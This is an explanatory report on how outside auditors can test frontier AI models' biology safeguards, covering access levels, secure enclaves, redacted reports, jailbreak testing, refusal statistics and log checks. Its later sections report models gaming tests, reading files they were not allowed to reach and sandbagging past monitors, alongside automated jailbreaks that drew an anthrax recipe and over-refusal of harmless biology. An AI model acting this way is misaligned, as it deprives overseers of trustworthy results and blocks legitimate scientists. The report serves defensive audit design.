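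The investigation at OpenAI shows how hard planning can be. METR and Redwood Research expected to spend two days on site and needed six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, and their AI-assisted analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire level 1 audit.

Embedded evaluators also learn things by accident. They overhear conversations and pick up how engineers approach problems, and redaction can't prevent that. Charnock and colleagues propose seating them away from unrelated work, giving them company laptops, logging their activity, limiting what they take off site and making them wait before they join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. An evaluator under such a rule could be a smaller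 risk than an engineer who can move straight to a competitor.

Company laptops and activity logs protect the company better than they protect the evaluator, because a developer that can see what an evaluator types can also see the secret test questions and which safeguard the evaluator will attack next. Evaluators who stay for a long time may also become friendly with the people they are assessing, so the paper suggests having colleagues who do not work at the company review the findings.

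Charnock and colleagues believe the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. The flaws at Anthropic are good evidence that employee-like access is useful, but the case rests on two short visits to companies that had agreed to them. The paper mentions biology only as a later application, where having evaluators work on site might be safer than giving them remote access to a model's dangerous abilities.

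### Matching security to the kind of access

Security rules for access should depend on what someone could do with it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to work out such rules in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute. They consulted 39 experts, many of them in three workshops in late 2025. The experts included evaluators, security specialists and people from AI companies. Google supported the project. The framework covers private evaluators who test closed models, but not government regulators.

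The framework has three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model queries and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and may let the evaluator retrain it on new data. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the training data.

Hurel and colleagues then rate how far different kinds of access would help someone steal the model, rebuild it, tamper with it, get past its safeguards or use it to do harm. They also consider accidental leaks, stolen passwords and access that outlasts the evaluation. A high rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, a medium rating that it helps considerably, and a low rating that it helps only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

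| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Getting past safeguards | Use as a weapon | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Seeing test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |

The ability to change a model ranks as the most dangerous kind of access, because someone could remove the model's safeguards or plant a hidden flaw. A biology auditor rarely needs it. An auditor who wants to test how easily further training undoes the model's refusals can experiment on an isolated copy at the company, and the company then deletes the copy.

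Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and some fit biology poorly. The results of a biology test can include a correct answer about making a pathogen more dangerous, even though test results may carry a low risk of weaponisation in most fields. The high rating for getting past safeguards by sending queries is also a poor measure of the risk from auditors, since every customer can send queries. Auditors add risk through their access to versions with the safeguards switched off. None of the categories covers customers' private conversations.

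The framework's list of precautions is more useful because it assigns responsibility for each one. Developers should provide protected computing environments and passwords that expire automatically. Developers and evaluators share the duty to screen staff, review records of each session, store transcripts safely and close accounts when the work ends. The framework also cites the case of LLaMA, a model that Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023. The whole model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and a developer cannot recall copied files by cancelling a password.

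### Secret questions on a secret model

A secure enclave could protect the developer and the auditor at the same time. It is protected hardware in which a computation can run without the computer's operator seeing the data. As Trask and colleagues describe it, an evaluation would go roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's digital signature.
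2. One side rents a machine with such a chip and loads the testing software. The chip signs a fingerprint of that software, a short code that would change if anyone altered the program.
3. Both sides compare the fingerprint with that of the software they expect. If it matches, the developer sends the model and the auditor sends the questions, both encrypted.
4. The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved, and sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them.
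5. The enclave shuts down, and its temporary encryption keys disappear.

Both sides may want to hide some of their code, but neither wants to approve a program it cannot read. Trask and colleagues therefore restrict the hidden code to an approved list of functions, none of which can send data out. The auditor can then be confident that the hidden code cannot copy the questions, even without knowing what it calculates.

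In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the first trial between two organisations, working with staff from Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used no real secrets. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reviewing and approving. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) notes that the evaluator could bring its own questions instead of relying on the developer's data, an advantage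 over many earlier arrangements.

A later pilot, which Google DeepMind and its partners reported in November 2026, used real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used reserved questions that no model had ever processed. The questions belong to AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered chemical and biological hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers, and AVERI could not see the model's weights. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second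 test with its own secret questions about harmful content in the Singaporean context.

This is the closest public case to testing a secret model with secret biology questions, although biology was only one of several subjects. The pilot shows that two organisations can make the arrangement work, but Trask and colleagues give no scores, so it does not show how well Gemini refuses dangerous biology requests.

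AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways. AVERI went ahead knowing that Google could not remove all its proprietary code from the software that runs the model, so nobody could check all of that code or restrict it to the approved list. Outsiders also could not rebuild one layer of the system from its source code to confirm the fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what was running. An enclave's guarantee normally assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker will not conspire against the user, but here the cloud provider belonged to the same company as the model's developer. The arrangement was still better than sending the questions through the public interface, because Google would have had to tamper with the system deliberately to see them, whereas ordinary logs can leak questions through carelessness.

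The protected hardware slows the computation by less than 5%, so the main burden is the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. The pilot's model ran on a single graphics processor, but the largest models need many, and the enclave would also have to protect the connections between them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. That weakness is probably acceptable for a company audit, but it would not be for an agreement between rival states.

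Cryptographers have proposed replacing trusted hardware with zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove that a certain model produced a certain result without revealing the model. Producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model, and the idea remains a proposal for frontier models. It also tends to protect the developer's secrets but not the auditor's. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that two such proposals assume the developer can see the whole audit, including the questions.

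Another proposal would add a tamper-resistant processor to AI chips. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the device could confirm that an evaluation ran on the relevant model and reveal only the result. It might also prove that a developer had tested a model at regular intervals during training, which nobody can determine by inspecting the finished model. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years.

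### What a correct computation leaves unproved

Even if an enclave certifies that a model blocked 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and nobody tampered with the calculation, the developer may have tested a different model from the one the public uses. Scher and Thiergart treat this as a separate problem from security and suggest comparing the weights and code in the enclave with those in public use. For a biology safeguard, the comparison also has to include the classifier, its blocking threshold and the list of exempt customers.

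The questions may also be bad. If 900 of the 1,000 ask directly for a weapon and the other 100 use simple disguises, the certificate will accurately report a nearly worthless result. Secrecy makes such flaws harder to notice, because a developer cannot object to a question it has never seen. A third biologist, whom both sides trust, could check before the test that the questions cover the stages of making a weapon. Scher and Thiergart note that the science of evaluation is still immature, so even a secure test of the right model may fail to measure the property that matters.

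A certificate also covers only one run. Trask and colleagues cite a finding by Singh and colleagues that one leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and published the best result. An enclave could have issued a valid certificate for each version. To prevent such selective reporting, the two sides would have to name the model and the questions before the first run and record every run in a log that neither can edit.

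Finally, a test in an enclave uses an isolated copy of the model, so it would not check how accounts are monitored over time or detect unguarded access through a cloud reseller. An auditor could use an enclave for the questions that most need protection and ordinary accounts for the rest.

### Keeping hazardous biology in few hands

Enclaves hide each side's secrets from the other, but hazardous information is dangerous no matter who has it. In the Gemini pilot, Google never saw the answers, while AVERI's staff read them to grade them. If a model had explained how to overcome a difficult step in making a weapon, the graders would have learned how.

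The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how testers at Britain's AI Security Institute asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then sent it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a recipe and a list of materials and equipment. The New York Times agreed to withhold the AI system's name for safety reasons. That probably protected the public while the method still worked, but it left readers unable to tell which company's safeguards had failed.

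Hurel and colleagues recommend vetting evaluators and varying their access according to their security clearance and the scope of the test. Even a vetted evaluator could lose a laptop, so it also helps to divide the work. If a test covers ten stages of making a weapon, five graders could each see two stages, and only one senior biologist would see all ten and judge how the answers fit together.

Governments can also hold the test questions. In 2024 the British institute tested five public models on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions that experts had written for it, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. A government can store such questions securely and draw on secret knowledge of real weapons programmes to write them. But outside scientists cannot check the quality of the questions, and private auditors would need an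 official's permission to use them.

Most people who rely on an audit need only the scores. Grading whether the model refused is safer than grading how useful its answer was, because nobody has to study the answer in detail. For tests of usefulness, an automated grader inside the enclave could release only a number, and a vetted biologist could check a small sample of its decisions. But detailed scores are also sensitive, because an attacker who sees that a model answers nine out of ten requests about one stage knows where to start. The public score should therefore combine the stages, with a warning if the safeguard failed badly on any of them.

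Hurel and colleagues also want contracts to require evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous dual-use abilities within a set number of hours. The message should go to a few named people through a secure channel, since a general bug report could expose the harmful answer to hundreds of employees.

### Three versions of the report

Brundage and colleagues propose a summary or redacted report for the public and a complete one for the company's executives and board and, in some cases, regulators. In biology, a separate third version for regulators is better, because they rarely need the working attacks that the company needs to make repairs.

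Suppose that an auditor finds a disguise that gets 30 out of 100 dangerous requests past a classifier.

- The **public version**, released after the repair, states that the classifier missed its 99% target, by how much, and for how long. It also gives the level of assurance behind each finding, lists the requests for access that the company refused, and states whether any redaction affects the conclusions.
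- The **regulator-only version** adds which stages of making a weapon the missed requests concerned, which routes to the model had the gap, and how many accounts might have exploited it. A regulator needs these facts to decide whether to restrict the model.
- The **company-only version** adds the disguise itself and the records of the successful attacks.

The auditor should keep its unused questions out of all three reports, because the company could train its classifier on them. It should also word the verdict identically in all three, so that the company cannot receive a warning while the public receives reassurance. The Illinois act would need to change to allow this arrangement, because it gives officials the same redacted report as everyone else.

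Existing evaluations have given companies broader rights to cut text. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report on its incident, except an agreed description of the scope and terms, although the report discusses how much the redactions matter. METR's Frontier Risk Report left out some supporting context without marking each omission. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter and a much narrower right to redact. They also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public was told that the evaluation took place. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but the public would then see mostly reports favorable to companies.

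### Access terms for one audit

The table applies these methods to a single audit of a biology classifier. The last column follows the managed access rule that a site must offer a substitute for whatever it hides. The terms are suggestions and would need adjusting for each company.

| Sensitive information | Who may see it | In what form | What the developer owes if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
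| Business secrets, such as the classifier's rules and the list of exempt customers | Two named auditors, who may not join a competitor for a year | Originals in a reading room; no copies leave | An engineer runs requests that the auditor picks on the spot and shows how the classifier scores each one; for the customer list, the auditor gets a count and interviews customers drawn at random |
| Hazardous biological detail, such as dangerous questions and the model's answers | Two vetted biologists; everyone else sees scores | Questions inside an enclave; answers on a computer with no network connection | A government specialist whom both sides accept grades the answers and reports the scores |
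| Methods of defeating the safeguard | The red team and the engineers who make the repair | The full method in the company-only report; a general description elsewhere | The auditor replays earlier attacks through a tool that shows only whether each one worked |
| Users' private data | One auditor | A random sample of the auditor's choosing, without identifying details; totals for the rest | The auditor's own program counts entries in the full logs and releases only the totals |

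Some of these substitutes are weaker than the originals. A demonstration with 50 requests shows only how the classifier handles those 50, while the written rules might reveal a gap that nobody thought to test. Private data is hard to share even when the developer cooperates. A question about an unpublished experiment can identify a scientist even without a name, but removing the experiment too may leave the auditor unable to judge whether the classifier was right to block the question.

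Counting programs and replay tools also depend on records the developer keeps. An auditor can check those records by sending, say, 200 requests from accounts the developer does not recognise, then looking for them in the logs. If the logs randomly omitted 2% of traffic, the auditor would have only about a 2% chance of finding all 200. The check would not detect the omissions if they were all from a route on which the auditor had no account, such as a version of the model built for one large customer.

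## Testing whether the safeguards work

A developer's records are more useful to an auditor who can compare them with records someone else keeps. UN inspectors in Iraq compared what foreign companies had sold the country with what its government said it had used. The difference helped end four years of denials about biological weapons.

### Seventeen tons of growth medium

Growth medium is the food in which laboratories grow bacteria. According to an April report by the UN (1995), Iraq imported nearly 39 tons of it in 1988 and said the order was for diagnostic tests in hospitals. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of such media a year. The 1988 imports would have lasted them more than 190 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years.

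The packaging did not fit Iraq's explanation either. Medium spoils quickly once opened, so suppliers normally sell it to diagnostic laboratories in packs of a kilogram or less. Iraq's came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The order also left out the types hospitals use most, and the types it included were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacteria that make botulinum toxin.

The inspectors found about 22 tons still in storage, which left 17 tons missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing drums to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed them and all the paperwork after the Gulf War. By this account, only hospitals in regions with riots had received any. Nobody had resupplied the damaged hospitals, although plenty of the same medium remained in storage. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted that officials had "recreated" them.

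Much of the pressure on Iraq came from records it did not control. In December 1994 the inspectors asked several governments about sales of biological materials to Iraq, and Israel supplied documents on 10 tons of growth medium from a British company, as the news agency JTA reported. UNMOVIC, the commission that took over the inspections in 1999, later called suppliers' information "crucial" for judging Iraq's declarations.

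Iraq admitted on July 1, 1995, that it had run an offensive programme. It then submitted new figures for the agent it had produced and the medium it had consumed. According to an October report by the UN (1995), the inspectors strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted these figures to account for the missing drums. Iraq withdrew that declaration too in August, after General Hussein Kamel left the country, and acknowledged that it had filled bombs and missile warheads. Matching totals are weak evidence if the party supplying them knows what the inspectors expect to find.

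The method showed that Iraq's account was false but did not establish what had happened. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which introduces a former inspector's memoir, puts the imports of growth medium at 42 tonnes and the missing amount at 20. In 1999 the UN concluded that it could not draw up a material balance for the programme because neither side of the calculation had a firm basis. The missing medium alone did not prove that Iraq had made weapons. The inspectors inferred a high risk of this from the medium and other purchases, such as a dryer that produced particles of the right size to inhale.

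Inspectors cannot count microbes reliably because microbes multiply. They can still do useful accounting in biology by tracking something that stays countable, such as the food microbes eat. Comparing a buyer's account of its purchases with the seller's invoices also takes much less force than searching a country under powers won in a war.

### Samples and collections

The industry veterans who planned trial inspections for CSIS in 2004 wanted physical evidence as well as documents. They considered sampling the best way to find a "smoking gun", apart from reading the records. But in a routine inspection of a manufacturing plant, inspectors would automatically receive a sample only of the finished product.

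They would also check the plant's collection of microbial strains against its records. Any discrepancy, such as a vial missing from the catalogue or a catalogue entry with no vial, would need an explanation. It would not prove a violation, but it would help inspectors decide where to look next.

An AI auditor samples the finished product by sending requests to the public model. The developer's stored model versions, including those that have not been trained to refuse harmful requests, are the closest equivalent to a strain collection. The auditor could pick ten of these versions and ask who can run each one and with which safeguards. If one of the ten is missing from the developer's declaration, the auditor has found an omission that test requests to the public model would not reveal.

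### Government testers in 2025

The most detailed public account of an outside attack on biology safeguards is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which covers tests of the company's own safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute began the tests in May 2025. It tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and continued through their releases that summer. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden questions.

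OpenAI gave them much more than a customer would have:

- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards
- versions of the model with some of its guardrails removed
- the company's internal rules on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations.

OpenAI also switched off individual safeguards so that the testers could probe the others separately, and it stopped banning the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again.

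The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies and training some classifiers further. Some of the faults were in the configuration rather than the classifiers, and meant that harmful material could enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. A tester who examined only the classifiers would have missed these faults.

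By the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many alerts while the jailbreaks were being developed. OpenAI concluded that it would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. This is plausible, but the testers worked with bans switched off, so their results don't show whether anyone would have acted on the alerts in time. The testers also had inside knowledge that made the task easier for them than it would be for an outsider.

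OpenAI does not report how many hours the institute spent. It mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns on its biology safeguards.

CAISI, the American government's testing body, has examined the biological and chemical abilities of OpenAI's models, but this doesn't test whether safeguards contain those abilities. The red-teaming that OpenAI describes concerned computer security. In July 2025 CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent and at first thought them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with another kind of attack and took control of the agent's session in about half of its attempts. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Biology auditors can learn from this case, because testers who had dismissed each flaw on its own would have missed the danger.

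### The latest tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, includes results from SecureBio, which used its BioTIER test. The test mixes harmless biology with dangerous requests, some of them heavily disguised. The table shows these results beside those from OpenAI's own tests and compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

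| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio: dangerous requests refused, with safeguards on | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests allowed, with safeguards on | 99% | 95.3% |
| OpenAI: severe requests answered safely, model alone | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: harmless biology requests not refused, model alone | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| OpenAI: stored attacks on high-risk biology that failed, model alone | 5.8% | 97.3% |

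Astra refused 82.9% of dangerous requests in one test and handled 99.8% safely in another, although the test with the lower score had more safeguards running. The two organisations that ran the tests used different requests and may disagree about which ones a model should refuse. SecureBio also noted, when it tested Sol, that the answers that got through varied a good deal in risk. An auditor who reports a refusal rate therefore needs to say who chose the requests and how dangerous the answers were when the model did not refuse.

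Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra's safeguards, using a testing interface that showed which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, which measure how much forbidden material an attack unlocks and how far it degrades the model's abilities. Those are sensible ways to rank attacks, but an attack that unlocked only one vital step in making a weapon might score low on the amount of material unlocked. OpenAI does not name the organisations or say how many hours they spent.

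OpenAI's automated attacks were on a far larger scale. One part of the campaign used an estimated 200,000 hours of GPU time just to run the model under attack. The attacking programs had access to Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. OpenAI reports that the searches found new jailbreaks for help with hacking, which it then took steps to block. It mentions no new ones for biology. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so all these results describe an older system.

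The capabilities that Anthropic's safeguards must block are more dangerous than they were a year ago. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. PureSource News reported that people in a reward programme had spent more than 1,000 hours testing Fable 5's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, and outside security organisations found none either.

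These clean results did not reassure the American government. According to SecureBio, officials feared people could get past Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and the company withdrew the model worldwide until the department lifted its restrictions. Officials raised their concerns in informal talks, and the two sides had no agreed procedure for deciding how much testing would have been enough.

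### How much a clean result proves

If testers make 300 independent attempts to get a dangerous answer and the safeguard blocks every one, they can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. A safeguard that failed 1% of the time would block all 300 attempts with a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. As a shortcut, testers can estimate the upper limit on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of attempts, provided none succeeded.

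A failure rate of 1% is not low enough to stop a persistent attacker. Someone with 100 independent tries would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The last column of the table shows how many attempts testers would need to make, all without success, before they could say with 95% confidence that such an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding.

| Attacker's tries | Chance of at least one success at a 1% failure rate | Clean test attempts needed |
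|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | about 580 |
| 100 | 63% | about 5,800 |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | about 58,000 |

The same reasoning applies to hours of testing. If testers spend 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, it is still possible, at 95% confidence, that testers of that skill would find one about every 330 hours on average. At that rate, if fifty equally skilled attackers each spent 20 hours, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one would succeed. The test on Fable 5 is still useful because it shows that a jailbreak that takes only an afternoon to find is very unlikely.

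These calculations assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of failure, which is rarely true. Testers often write a few questions and then rephrase them. If 300 requests consist of 30 questions in ten wordings each, and all wordings of a question pass or fail together, the testers have made only 30 independent attempts. A result with no failures then supports a failure rate below about 10%, not 1%.

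Attackers also adapt after a refusal, and those who succeed reuse the approach or share it. Some attackers do worse than the formula predicts because they try the same failing method 100 times. An auditor cannot predict from an average failure rate which kind of attacker will appear.

Scores depend heavily on the attacker. Sol scored 5.8% on the stored attacks, but OpenAI had generated those specifically to beat its earlier models, so the low score is weak evidence of how Sol handles ordinary traffic. Astra's 97.3% is also a poor guide to how it would handle attacks designed against it. It is more informative than a score on familiar material, because half of the attacks came from a program that OpenAI had not used in training. Even so, if each attack had an independent 2.7% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 25 tries, though the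 classifiers that run in the public service might still block the answer.

OpenAI runs a second test that fits the problem better, in which automated attackers converse with the model and adjust to its answers. The model passes at a given number of attempts only if it withstands all of them. Astra did better than earlier models. An auditor should ask for the pass rate at each number of attempts instead of a single average, because it shows how quickly protection weakens as an attacker persists.

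OpenAI argues that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help across many steps to build a weapon, and that refusals and bans would wear them down. If each try had a 1% chance of success and the attacker needed ten answers, they would need about 1,000 tries on average, many of which could raise an alert. A universal jailbreak defeats this argument because the attacker only has to find it once to ask all ten questions. Testers are therefore right to spend most of their time looking for universal jailbreaks, even if the average refusal rate is already high.

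### False alarms on legitimate biology

A safeguard that refused every question about biology would pass all of these tests, so the auditor also has to count refusals of harmless requests. In SecureBio's test, Astra refused about 17 percentage points more of the dangerous requests than Sol did, but it also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both measures across its general safety tests, but in OpenAI's own biology test Astra also refused slightly more harmless requests.

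Even a low refusal rate for harmless requests blocks many of them, because nearly all biology requests are harmless. A hypothetical service might receive a million biology requests a day, 100 of them dangerous. At Astra's rates, it would refuse 83 of the dangerous requests and about 47,000 harmless ones, so about one refusal in 570 would be of a dangerous request. At Sol's rates, it would refuse 66 dangerous requests and 10,000 harmless ones. Astra's newer safeguards would therefore stop 17 more dangerous requests a day and turn away 37,000 more harmless ones. SecureBio's harmless requests may be closer to dangerous topics than the average question is, so the actual number of harmless requests refused could be much lower.

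Too many false alarms also weaken the safeguard. Investigators cannot read 47,000 refused conversations a day, so a real attacker is easier to miss. Scientists who are repeatedly refused may move to a model with weaker safeguards, where the first developer can no longer see what they ask.

Company-wide averages hide this problem. PureSource News reported that when Anthropic launched Fable 5, the classifiers diverted no requests to a weaker model in at least 95% of sessions. Most users never ask about pathogens, so the figure could be this high even if the classifiers constantly interrupted virologists.

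An auditor could ask working biologists for requests from an ordinary week and report results separately for fields such as virology, toxicology and vaccine research. These harmless requests must be run with the same settings and on the same day as the dangerous ones. Otherwise a developer could report a high refusal rate from a strict threshold and a low false-alarm rate from a loose one, even though no single version of the product would have both.

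Graders need to read some answers as well as count refusals. The Frontier Model Forum describes an experimental safeguard that slows suspected attackers or gives them useless or wrong information without telling them. An automated grader could record that information as dangerous help. A legitimate scientist who received it could lose weeks in the laboratory, and the mistake would not appear in a count of refusals.

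### What the logs can add

A red team can find out whether someone could defeat a safeguard, but an auditor needs records to learn whether the safeguard was running for real customers last month.

To estimate the share of traffic that the classifier screened, the auditor should start from a list that the safeguards team does not keep, such as customers' bills or the invoices of cloud companies that resell the model. The auditor then draws 1,000 requests at random from that list and looks for each one in the classifier's log. If all 1,000 are there, the unscreened share is probably below 0.3%. A sample drawn from the log itself could not reveal unscreened traffic, because the log contains only requests that went through the classifier. The inspectors in Iraq started from suppliers' sales for the same reason.

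The auditor has to sample each route separately. If a version built for one customer carries 0.2% of all traffic, a random sample of 1,000 requests will include only about two from it, and the auditor could easily fail to notice if that version had no screening.

A request may also appear in the log without having been checked for danger. OpenAI screens conversations in two stages. A fast classifier decides whether the subject is relevant, and if it is, a slower model judges whether the answer is dangerous. A disguised request that the classifier mistakes for a cooking question never reaches the second stage. The auditor should therefore have a biologist check a sample of the requests that the first stage let through as irrelevant.

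**Exempt accounts.** Like Anthropic, OpenAI loosens some biology restrictions for vetted organisations, but it states that its programme still monitors them and blocks the highest-risk help. To test this, an auditor can get the list of exempt accounts from the system that grants access and check that each has recent monitoring records and a vetting file. If two of 100 randomly chosen accounts have no vetting file, the share missing across all exempt accounts could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, which is enough reason to check every account. The auditor can also compare each account's use with its stated project and check that exemptions end on time, so that one granted for a six-month vaccine study is not still active two years later.

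The UK institute's most reassuring finding depends on **the time from an alert to a ban**, because a universal jailbreak that sets off many alerts is only difficult to develop if someone acts on them. The median can hide long delays. If a developer bans 18 of 20 offenders within a day and the other two after 40 days, the median is under a day, but two attackers had more than a month to work. The auditor should report the longest delays and how many requests the model answered during them. The auditor should also include cases that are still open, since a list of completed bans leaves out the cases that are taking longest.

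Some accounts serve many people. OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier to each of their users, so that it can restrict one person without cutting off a whole company. Without these identifiers, an investigator may see thousands of users as one account, and a ban becomes much harder to justify. The auditor can ask what share of biology traffic arrives without them.

The simplest way to check that the public version matches the tested one is to compare digital fingerprints of the model, the classifier and their settings, taken during the test and later from the machines that serve customers. The auditor can also test from outside by sending the same kind of requests to both versions. Models do not always give the same answer twice, so the auditor has to compare block rates instead of individual answers. If the tested version blocked 99% of 1,000 requests and the public one blocked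 97% of another 1,000, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 700 comparisons. With 100 requests each, the same gap could easily be due to chance.

A mismatch can result from an honest mistake. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI corrected some scores on a health benchmark because it had run the tests with the wrong configuration. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outsiders who repeat a test often find such errors, but may need a nearly identical model and the exact original prompts.

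### How a test can mislead

The Trench introduces the memoir of a former inspector who considered unannounced visits by experts the UN's most powerful tool in Iraq, especially once teams lived there permanently. An AI developer that knows when auditors are coming can tighten a threshold before they arrive and loosen it again when they leave. Sending test requests from ordinary accounts before, during and after the audit would expose this, because a block rate that rises when the audit begins and falls when it ends would be hard to explain innocently.

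Testers can also examine the wrong thing without anyone acting in bad faith. OpenAI trained Astra to apply a stricter limit to biology for users the company considers high-risk. A red-teamer who sends hundreds of dangerous requests from one account may well be classed as high-risk, and would then be testing a stricter model than a new user gets. Testers need fresh accounts to notice the difference.

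When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, a weaker model answers instead. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic at first planned to alter some answers about AI development without telling the user, but changed course within 48 hours of being criticized. Users can now always see when the switch happens. If Anthropic had applied the original plan to biology, testers could have graded deliberately weakened answers while believing they were the model's best.

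The model's own behavior can spoil a test. OpenAI withdrew a biology test after finding that some trial versions of Astra had used a label in the test software to work out how many answers were correct. In September Anthropic reported that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but a model that can read such files may also find the answers to a test.

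Deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", would be harder to detect. OpenAI found that when researchers instructed Astra to sandbag, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging, which is somewhat reassuring, but less so now that a model has been shown to evade such monitoring. Sandbagging is most dangerous in tests of ability, because a model that deliberately does badly on questions about pathogens makes its safeguards look unnecessary.

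| What goes wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The developer knows when the test will happen | Block rates or settings change just before the audit and change back after it |
| The testers get a special configuration | The public service blocks fewer of the same requests, or the digital fingerprints differ |
| The testers' accounts attract stricter treatment | Refusals rise as an account ages, and a fresh account gets more answers |
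| The developer has trained on the questions | The model blocks old questions but answers new ones of equal difficulty |
| The attacks are out of date | Stored attacks fail, while attackers who adapt soon succeed |
| The grader counts badly | Biologists who read a sample of answers disagree with the automated scores |
| The model hides its ability | Its scores jump after a little extra training, or when the test looks like ordinary work |
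| The report leaves out bad runs | Computing records list more test runs than the report does |

Some flaws in testing make safeguards look weaker than they are. The UK institute's testers could read the monitors' reasoning, and their accounts were never banned, so their successes overstate what an ordinary attacker could do. An auditor can correct for this by giving a second team only the access a customer has, with account bans turned on. If the first team gets past the safeguards and the second does not, the developer still needs to fix the vulnerability but has more time to do it.
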